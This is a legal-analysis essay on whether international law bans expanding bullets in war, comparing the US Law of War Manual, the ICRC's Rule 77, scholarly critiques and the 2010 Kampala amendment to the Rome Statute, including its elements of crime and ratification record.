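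After a review with the State Department in 2013, the US Defense Department concluded that the Declaration's ban does not reflect customary law. It called this consistent with the country's longstanding position. The department's Law of War Manual, first issued in June 2015, takes the same view. Under the Manual, expanding bullets are "only prohibited if they are calculated to cause superfluous injury", the test that applies to any weapon. The editors' statement that no state had claimed such a right is therefore out of date.

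The July 2023 edition of the Law of War Manual was the third update, according to *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*. Its main changes concerned how commanders decide whether a person or object is a lawful target. In 2026, Chas still presents the Manual's passage on expanding bullets as the American position.

The department gives several reasons for this position, including Captain Crozier's complaint that nobody at The Hague had shown that the British bullet caused needlessly cruel wounds. Crozier had a point, because delegates relied on tests in which Professor Paul von Bruns of Tübingen fired into animal carcasses, and British critics replied that he had used soft-nosed German sporting bullets instead of dum-dums. But a rule can become customary if states later accept it, even if the evidence first offered for it was poor.

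The department also argues that armies avoided these bullets for technical reasons, such as the risk of malfunction. It interprets the war crime defined in 1998 as covering only bullets calculated to cause superfluous injury. Finally, it argues that the wide use of expanding bullets by police forces would be strange if governments thought them inherently inhumane.

### Why police may use them

Police in New York, Switzerland, France and elsewhere use expanding bullets to stop a dangerous person at once without the bullet passing through and hitting a bystander. Boothby reports that the ICRC study acknowledges this practice in "several" states but says it does not contradict Rule 77, because the police use the bullets outside armed conflict and their guns deliver less energy than a rifle.

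The damage a bullet does depends on how much energy it gives up inside the body. *Permitted for law enforcement purposes but prohibited in the conduct of hostilities* (2017) gives figures for the old British .303 rifle cartridge and a common police pistol cartridge. The .303 expanding bullet left the barrel with 3,136 joules and gave up about 80 per cent of that in the body, or about 2,500 joules. The earlier jacketed bullet gave up about 20 per cent, which is roughly 630 joules at the same starting energy. The 9-millimetre pistol bullet starts with only 490 joules, so even if it expands and stops in the body, it releases less energy there than the jacketed rifle bullet did.

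Coupland and Loye, whom the article quotes, write that about 12 per cent of people given surgical care die from an abdominal wound made with 500 joules of energy. At 3,000 joules, more than half die, and the proportion may be close to 90 per cent.

These figures rebut the American argument about pistols, but police sometimes use rifles too. In March 2000 a Swiss police sniper killed a barricaded gunman with an expanding bullet from a military rifle. The law limits when police may shoot more strictly than it limits soldiers, and this compensates for the more severe wound. Under United Nations principles, police may intentionally kill only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life, whereas a soldier may shoot an enemy combatant who threatens nobody at that moment, unless the enemy has surrendered or been put out of action.

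Boothby objects that in many countries soldiers and police use much the same weapons and are sometimes the same people. He also cites Kenneth Watkin, who found in 2006 that rather more than "several" states used these bullets for policing. He argues that if the ICRC study treats shared weapons as a reason to apply one rule in all wars, it is illogical to ignore them in policing.

*Permitted for law enforcement purposes but prohibited in the conduct of hostilities* proposes drawing the line by the purpose of the operation. On this view, a planned hostage rescue falls under police rules even during a war, because its aim is to save civilians. The rescuers may use expanding bullets but may kill only to protect life. Ordinary troops should not carry expanding bullets, because a soldier could hardly change ammunition each time the legal situation changed.

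The American Manual records that US forces have used expanding bullets in hostage rescues and counter-terrorism operations, some of them during armed conflicts. Under this approach, the rescues could be lawful even if Rule 77 is correct, so they are weak evidence against the rule. A raid meant only to kill enemy fighters would be much harder to reconcile with it.

### The dispute over manuals and belief

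The United States criticised the ICRC study as a whole before publishing its view of expanding bullets. In November 2006 John Bellinger, the State Department's legal adviser, and William Haynes, the Defense Department's general counsel, wrote to the president of the ICRC. They published their criticisms the next year in *A US government response to the International Committee of the Red Cross* (Bellinger and Haynes 2007).

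Bellinger and Haynes complained that the editors had relied too much on manuals and too little on what armies do in battle. A manual may repeat a treaty the state has joined, or set out a policy the government does not regard as law. The United States applies its manuals in every kind of conflict but does not accept that the law always requires this. Bellinger and Haynes also accused the editors of inferring opinio juris from practice instead of proving it separately, and they wanted more weight given to states with a distinctive history of fighting wars.

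The letter examined four rules in detail, including Rule 78 on explosive bullets but not Rule 77 on expanding bullets. The authors said they did not necessarily disagree with every rule in the study, so the letter is evidence of a general objection to the study's method, not of a specific objection to the ban on expanding bullets.

Henckaerts replied that the law cannot be inferred from combat alone, because only official reactions show whether other states regard an act, such as an attack on civilians, as a breach. He gave military manuals considerable weight because one manual can shape the conduct of a whole army over many operations. He added that, for a ban, not using the weapon also counts as practice, though abstention is hard to measure. He said the editors had examined opinio juris separately for each rule, even where the commentary did not set out the analysis.

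The objection about manuals is weaker for expanding bullets than for many other rules, because armies have mostly done what the manuals require. The criticism about belief is more serious. Henckaerts's point about abstention does not answer the claim that armies had practical reasons for using jacketed bullets. The bans that non-parties have written into their laws and manuals are a better response, although the quality of that evidence varies from state to state.

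Giving more weight to states with long experience of war would not clearly favour the American position either, because Britain has such experience and its manual supports the ban.

### Greenwood's doubt and Boothby's narrower rule

Christopher Greenwood, a British international lawyer, raised a different objection at a 2001 workshop on bullet wounds. Parks, who opposed the ban himself, reported his remarks, and Boothby summarises them. Greenwood doubted that the Declaration was customary law. He considered expanding bullets that might be more accurate than jacketed ones, or less likely to ricochet or pass through the target. He asked whether the worse wound to the fighter would really be superfluous if such bullets made civilians safer in a crowded city.

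Chas recounts that J. B. Hamilton and Arthur Barker had already defended the British bullet by arguing that it injured one man, while a jacketed bullet might go through two or three.

One reply to Greenwood's argument is that the law does not let armies protect civilians by inflicting worse injuries on combatants. In 1996 the International Court of Justice called both the protection of civilians and the ban on unnecessary suffering "cardinal" principles and did not rank one above the other. But Greenwood's argument does not depend on a ranking, because if only an expanding bullet will stop a suicide bomber in time, the extra injury has a purpose and is arguably not superfluous.

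Such an exception is hard to keep narrow, since Ardagh had defended the bullet at The Hague with much the same argument. Greenwood makes a good case for using expanding bullets in hostage rescues and similar emergencies, but he does not show that states have accepted their general use in war.

Boothby has "no doubt" that a customary rule on expanding bullets exists, but he doubts that the ICRC worded it correctly. Its phrase "bullets which expand" could mean bullets designed to expand, bullets that normally expand in their intended use, or any bullet that can expand. The widest meaning could cover ordinary ammunition that deforms in unusual conditions. He would make the rule depend on what the designer intended and link it to superfluous injury.

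Henckaerts had rejected a similar wording for Rule 78 because it would require proving what the designer intended. He preferred to ask what a bullet foreseeably does in normal use. His point also applies to Rule 77, since a manufacturer could describe almost any expanding bullet as a means of improving accuracy. Boothby ties his rule to superfluous injury, which brings it close to the American test, although he accepts a customary rule that the United States denies.

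He warns that the customary ban could become unsustainable if a significant number of states stock expanding bullets for wars with other states, or regularly use them in such wars. He compares it to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which later developments overtook. Finabel (2026) lists explosive ammunition that has since become commonplace, from 40-millimetre grenades to heavy machine-gun rounds, much of which appears to violate the 1868 text. Apart from the American pistol cartridges, expanding bullets have not spread through armies in this way.

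### Could the United States be exempt?

A customary rule does not bind a persistent objector, meaning a state that openly and consistently objected to the rule while it was forming. The exemption covers only that state, and objections that begin after the rule has formed do not count. The American Manual makes the broader claim that no state is bound by a customary ban, but if that claim failed, the United States could claim the exemption instead.

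Henckaerts accepts that France, Britain and the United States persistently objected to applying a rule on severe environmental damage to nuclear weapons. He allows that the United States may also be exempt from that rule for conventional weapons, but says that the United States would have to prove this itself.

The American record on expanding bullets begins with Crozier's vote in 1899 and the decision not to join the Declaration. Neither is enough, because a state can refuse a treaty without objecting to a later customary rule. The United States would need to have said publicly, over the decades when the rule was forming, that it remained free to use these bullets. The legal opinion on the shooting forum gives that claim some support, but the teaching material that accepted the ban as custom counts against it. The objection became clear only with the 2013 review and the Manual, which was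 too late if the rule had formed by 2005, as Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck maintain.

It is also unclear how far the Manual represents the country's position. In the Lieber Institute's *The July 2023 Revision of the DoD Law of War Manual* (2024), the law professor James Schoettler points out that the Manual is expressly not meant to state the views of the whole government, and that the Defense Department remains free to change its position. The department did so in 2023, when it accepted that customary law presumes people to be civilians unless information shows otherwise, which it had denied for decades. Schoettler nonetheless expects most experts to treat the Manual's new position on civilians as that of the United States. The case for treating its position on expanding bullets the same way is stronger, because the State Department took part in the 2013 review.

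## The war crime of 1998 and its extension to civil wars in 2010

The dispute over customary law also affects individual soldiers, because using expanding bullets in war can be a crime. As early as 1919, a commission of the Paris Peace Conference listed the "use of explosive or expanding bullets" among the war crimes it wanted punished, according to *Prohibited Weapons and the Belgian Amendment* (2010), a post on a blog about the International Criminal Court (ICC). The ICC tries individuals for war crimes under the Rome Statute, a treaty that states adopted in 1998. At first, the Statute made using expanding bullets a crime only in wars between states. In 2010 its members extended the crime to civil wars, which required them to say how far the ban went.

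### The crime without the general participation clause

Article 8(2)(b)(xix) of the Statute copies the Declaration's description of the banned bullets, including its examples. Arne Willy Dahl, a former Judge Advocate General of Norway, explains in *ICC Statute Article 8(2)(b)(xix)* (2017) that the words "such as" show the list is not complete, but that a bullet must still expand or flatten easily to qualify. Pointed bullets that make large wounds by turning early in the body therefore seem to fall outside the crime.

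The negotiators left out the Declaration's general participation clause, so a soldier can commit the crime in any war between states, even if his own state never joined the Declaration or a non-party has entered the war. This is good evidence that they regarded the ban as customary law for such wars, since the omission would be hard to explain if they had thought the ban bound only the Declaration's parties.

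A defence lawyer could still dispute this. The Statute describes the crimes in this list as serious violations of existing law, "within the established framework of international law", so if the accused came from a state outside the Declaration, the lawyer could argue that no existing law banned the bullets. A court that agreed would restore much of the limit that the negotiators left out.

A draft from April 1998 included the same crime for civil wars. The Rome conference dropped it, although Sweden and Australia objected. The negotiators also wrote a general crime of using weapons that cause superfluous injury, but it covers only weapons listed in an annex, and in 2010 the annex still did not exist.

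### What a prosecutor must prove

The elements of crimes, which the ICC consults when it interprets the Statute, list five facts that must be proved for this crime. The first is that the accused employed certain bullets. Case Matrix Network's *Art. 8(2)(b)(xix) Employing prohibited bullets*, an online legal guide, adds that the use must be intentional, which excludes an accidental shot.

The second is that using the bullets violates the law of armed conflict "because they expand or flatten easily in the human body". Under this wording, expansion itself makes a bullet unlawful, which is closer to the ICRC's Rule 77 than to the American test.

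The third element requires the accused to have been aware that, because of the bullets' nature, using them "would uselessly aggravate suffering or the wounding effect". A soldier who fires the cartridges he was issued without knowing that they expand is therefore not guilty. The quoted wording comes from the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which condemned weapons that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men".

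It is less clear whether a soldier meets this element if he knows that the bullets expand but has a good reason to use them. The element refers to the nature of the bullets, not to the particular shot, so a prosecutor could argue that the extra injury counts as useless whatever the soldier's reason. On that view, the soldier need only know what kind of bullet he is firing. Boothby argues instead that a worse wound is not useless if it serves a military purpose. His reading would bring the crime close to the general rule against superfluous injury.

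The last two elements are that the shooting took place in the context of an international armed conflict and was associated with it, and that the accused knew the facts that made the situation an armed conflict. The accused does not need to have known the conflict's legal classification.

Judges may have some freedom to depart from these elements. Article 21 of the Statute requires the ICC to apply them, but article 9 says only that they "shall assist" it. Boothby concludes that judges must take the elements into account but are not strictly bound by them.

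### Belgium's proposal

Belgium proposed the extension to civil wars in October 2009, in a letter printed in the International Criminal Court's *Report of the Bureau on the Review Conference* (2009). The amendment covered expanding bullets, poison and poisonous gas. Eighteen other states sponsored it, including Germany, Mexico, Switzerland and Cambodia. Belgium wanted the same rules to apply in international and civil wars. The ICRC supported the amendment with the moral argument that the Yugoslavia tribunal's judges had made in 1995.

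Belgium had also proposed two broader amendments on weapons such as anti-personnel mines and blinding lasers. The International Criminal Court's *Report of the Working Group on the Review Conference* (2009) records that Belgium withdrew them on 23 November 2009 because they had too little support. Many delegations supported Belgium's first amendment, though some reserved their position on its substance.

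*Prohibited Weapons and the Belgian Amendment* calls the surviving proposal largely symbolic because it covered weapons that armies rarely used and left out those causing real concern. The post also gives a practical reason for caution about banning expanding bullets. Professor Françoise Hampson had pointed out that security forces might use them in riots to avoid hitting bystanders. A rule written for battles between armies could cause difficulties for a government fighting rebels in its own cities.

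### How the limits entered the text

The member states met in Kampala, Uganda, from 31 May to 11 June 2010. The American Society of International Law described the weapons amendment as by far the least controversial amendment there. The text of the new crime did not change in substance, but the resolution's preamble did.

The first draft, dated 30 May (International Criminal Court, *Draft resolution amending article 8 of the Rome Statute*, 2010), described the use of all three weapons in civil wars as a serious violation of customary law. A separate paragraph, citing consistent state practice, said that the ban on expanding bullets was "not applicable in all circumstances". It said the law prohibited their use in hostilities when the user was aware that they would uselessly aggravate suffering or the wound.

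By 4 June the negotiators had separated expanding bullets from poison and gas in the draft. The final preamble, printed in the International Criminal Court's *Resolutions and Declarations adopted by the Review Conference* (2010), calls the use of poison and gas a serious violation without qualification. It calls the use of expanding bullets "also a serious violation", but says a person commits the crime only by using them "to uselessly aggravate suffering" or the wound, "as reflected in customary international law". The conference adopted this text by consensus on 10 June as Resolution RC/Res.5.

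The May draft had limited the ban itself, while the final preamble limits the crime. The revision also made the test of the soldier's state of mind stricter, because someone can be aware that a bullet will aggravate a wound without firing it for that purpose. In *War crimes amendment negotiations* (2010), written on 4 June, the same blogger noticed the stricter test and wondered whether the negotiators had intended it. The conference adopted elements for the civil-war crime that still require only awareness, so the resolution contains both tests.

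The United States was not a member of the ICC but took part in the discussions as an observer. It was among the states that feared the amendment would criminalise legitimate uses, according to Brett Schaefer in the Heritage Foundation's *Aside from Aggression, U.S. Interests Being Protected in Kampala* (2010). It wanted to protect the use of hollow-point bullets to reduce the danger to hostages and civilians, and was also concerned about sniper ammunition with tips indented to improve accuracy. Schaefer thought the limiting sentence met both concerns.

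Other governments also accepted the limit. The International Criminal Court's *Report of the Working Group on other amendments* (2010) records the view that the use of poison and gas was "strictly forbidden", but that there was "no absolute prohibition" on expanding bullets. The report does not name the delegation that made this point, but the conference adopted the limiting sentence without a vote.

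### Police work during a civil war

The preamble also says that the ICC has no jurisdiction over law enforcement, because the conduct must be associated with an armed conflict. A policeman who shoots a bank robber with an expanding bullet in a country in a civil war does not commit the crime, because the robbery has nothing to do with the war.

Dahl says the law has not fully resolved whether the ban applies to soldiers doing police work. He advises looking at the alternatives, since it would make little sense to charge someone for choosing an expanding bullet when the lawful means would have endangered more civilians.

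Two states addressed the problem when they ratified the amendment. Verdragenbank's *Amendment to Article 8 of the Rome Statute*, the Dutch government's record, reproduces a Czech declaration that excludes police activities such as rescuing hostages and stopping hijackers from the ban, provided they do not amount to direct participation in an armed conflict. New Zealand's 2020 declaration expressly allows its armed forces, as well as its police, to use the bullets in law enforcement when they intend to avoid incidental harm to civilians. In these declarations, neither state claims a general right to use expanding bullets against enemy fighters.

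### The states that have ratified

The Kampala conference adopted the amendment by consensus, but the ICC cannot try the new crime everywhere. Under article 121(5) of the Statute, the amendment takes effect for each member state one year after that state ratifies it. The ICC may not try nationals of a member state that has not ratified the amendment for this crime, or anyone who commits it on that state's territory. The Kampala resolution applies the same exclusion to states outside the ICC.

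In a civil war in a state that has ratified the amendment, the ICC could try the government's soldiers for using expanding bullets, but not foreign troops fighting alongside them if those troops' own state had not ratified it. The blog post *War crimes amendment negotiations* objected that this made no sense, because the ICC could already try nationals of non-member states for the Statute's original crimes. Schaefer welcomed the result because it made the amendment "effectively irrelevant" to the United States.

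The amendment entered into force on 26 September 2012, a year after San Marino became the first state to ratify it. The United Nations' *Amendement à l'article 8 du Statut de Rome*, the official treaty record, lists 49 parties, fewer than half of the ICC's members. The most recent is Seychelles, which ratified on 1 July 2025. The Dutch record listed the same 49 parties in August 2026. Britain, France, Canada and Australia have not ratified, and neither have five of the original sponsors: Bolivia, Bulgaria, Burundi, Cambodia and Ireland.

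A government's failure to ratify does not prove that it rejects the ban. Boothby points out that the states at Kampala were describing acts they believed existing law already made criminal. On that view, ratification decides whether the ICC can hear a case, not whether using the bullets is unlawful.

### A suicide bomber in a crowd

Suppose a rebel fighter in a civil war walks into a crowded market wearing a bomb. A government soldier shoots him with a bullet that he knows will expand in the body. The soldier chose it because a jacketed bullet might pass through the bomber into the crowd, or leave the bomber able to set off the bomb. The attack is part of the war, so the soldier cannot simply say that he was acting as a policeman.

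Rule 77 as written makes the shot unlawful, because it bans the bullet in civil wars and has no exception for emergencies. The soldier's state would be in breach, although that alone would not make him a criminal.

The shooter is probably not guilty under the Kampala text. He used the bullet to save the crowd, not to increase the bomber's suffering, so his act falls outside the crime as the preamble describes it. The awareness element gives the same result if Boothby is right that an injury with a military purpose is not useless. A prosecutor could reply that the element concerns the nature of the bullet, but article 22 of the Statute requires judges to resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused.

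The American test would make the shot lawful, not merely exempt it from punishment. The test, set out in the Defense Department's manual, is whether a weapon is designed to cause more injury than military necessity justifies. In Just Security's *The DOD Law of War Manual Returns Hollow Point Bullets*, an American military lawyer argues that expanding bullets can pass this test because they may stop an enemy faster and endanger fewer bystanders. The lawyer also calls it a "critical oversight" that the relevant section of the manual does not explain why the bullets are not calculated to cause superfluous injury.

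The results differ more if the same soldier later fires the same ammunition at a rebel in an empty field, where a jacketed bullet would have worked as well. Rule 77 again forbids the shot. The American test may still allow it, because it depends mainly on what the bullet was designed to do. Under the Kampala text, the result depends on which part a judge follows. The soldier knew that the bullet would make a worse wound for no benefit, which could satisfy the awareness element. But he probably fired to stop the rebel, not to make him suffer, so under the preamble he would be acquitted.

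### Whether Kampala supports the ban

The resolution can be read as confirming a customary ban on expanding bullets in every armed conflict. The text of the crime repeats the 1899 wording without qualification, and the preamble calls the use of these bullets in civil wars a serious violation of the law. At a 2012 meeting described by crimeofaggression.info (2012), Gérard Dive said that the amendment brought the Statute further into line with customary law. The limiting sentence need not contradict this reading, because states often ban conduct without making it a crime. Boothby acknowledges that some may read the preamble to mean that the ban applies in all circumstances and the limit applies only to the crime.

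The other interpretation is that states accepted only a ban on superfluous injury. The American manual takes this view, and Chas quotes its conclusion that the crime "does not create or reflect a prohibition against expanding bullets as such". The words "as reflected in customary international law" come directly after the limit, which suggests that custom contains the same limit. The remark in the working group's report that there was no absolute prohibition also supports the American view.

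The drafting history weakens the American argument. The negotiators replaced a sentence saying that the ban did not apply in all circumstances with one about the crime. The limit also appears only in the paragraph on civil wars. The preamble's passage on the original crime, which covers wars between states, describes the use of expanding bullets as a serious violation and adds no condition. The American manual nevertheless applies its interpretation to both kinds of war.

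The resolution gives little support to applying Rule 77, as the ICRC worded it, to civil wars. States agreed that using expanding bullets in civil wars could be a crime, but only after adding a limit that Rule 77 does not contain. The resolution does not establish the American position either, because states did not agree that every other use was lawful.

A court might give the preamble little weight. Boothby says the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation would suggest reading the new crime in light of the preamble, but he sees "no certainty" that judges would do so. They could decide that the Statute already lists the law they must apply and that the definition of the crime is clear enough without the preamble. The soldier in the market would then have to rely on the awareness element.

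The blogger wrote in June 2010 that no one had ever been prosecuted for using prohibited weapons. The Yugoslavia tribunal could try people for using weapons "calculated to cause unnecessary suffering", but it had brought no such case. This evidence stops in 2010, so it does not rule out later charges, particularly in national courts. Dive noted that national laws often do not distinguish between international and civil wars, so a prosecutor in such a country might not need the Kampala amendment to bring a case.
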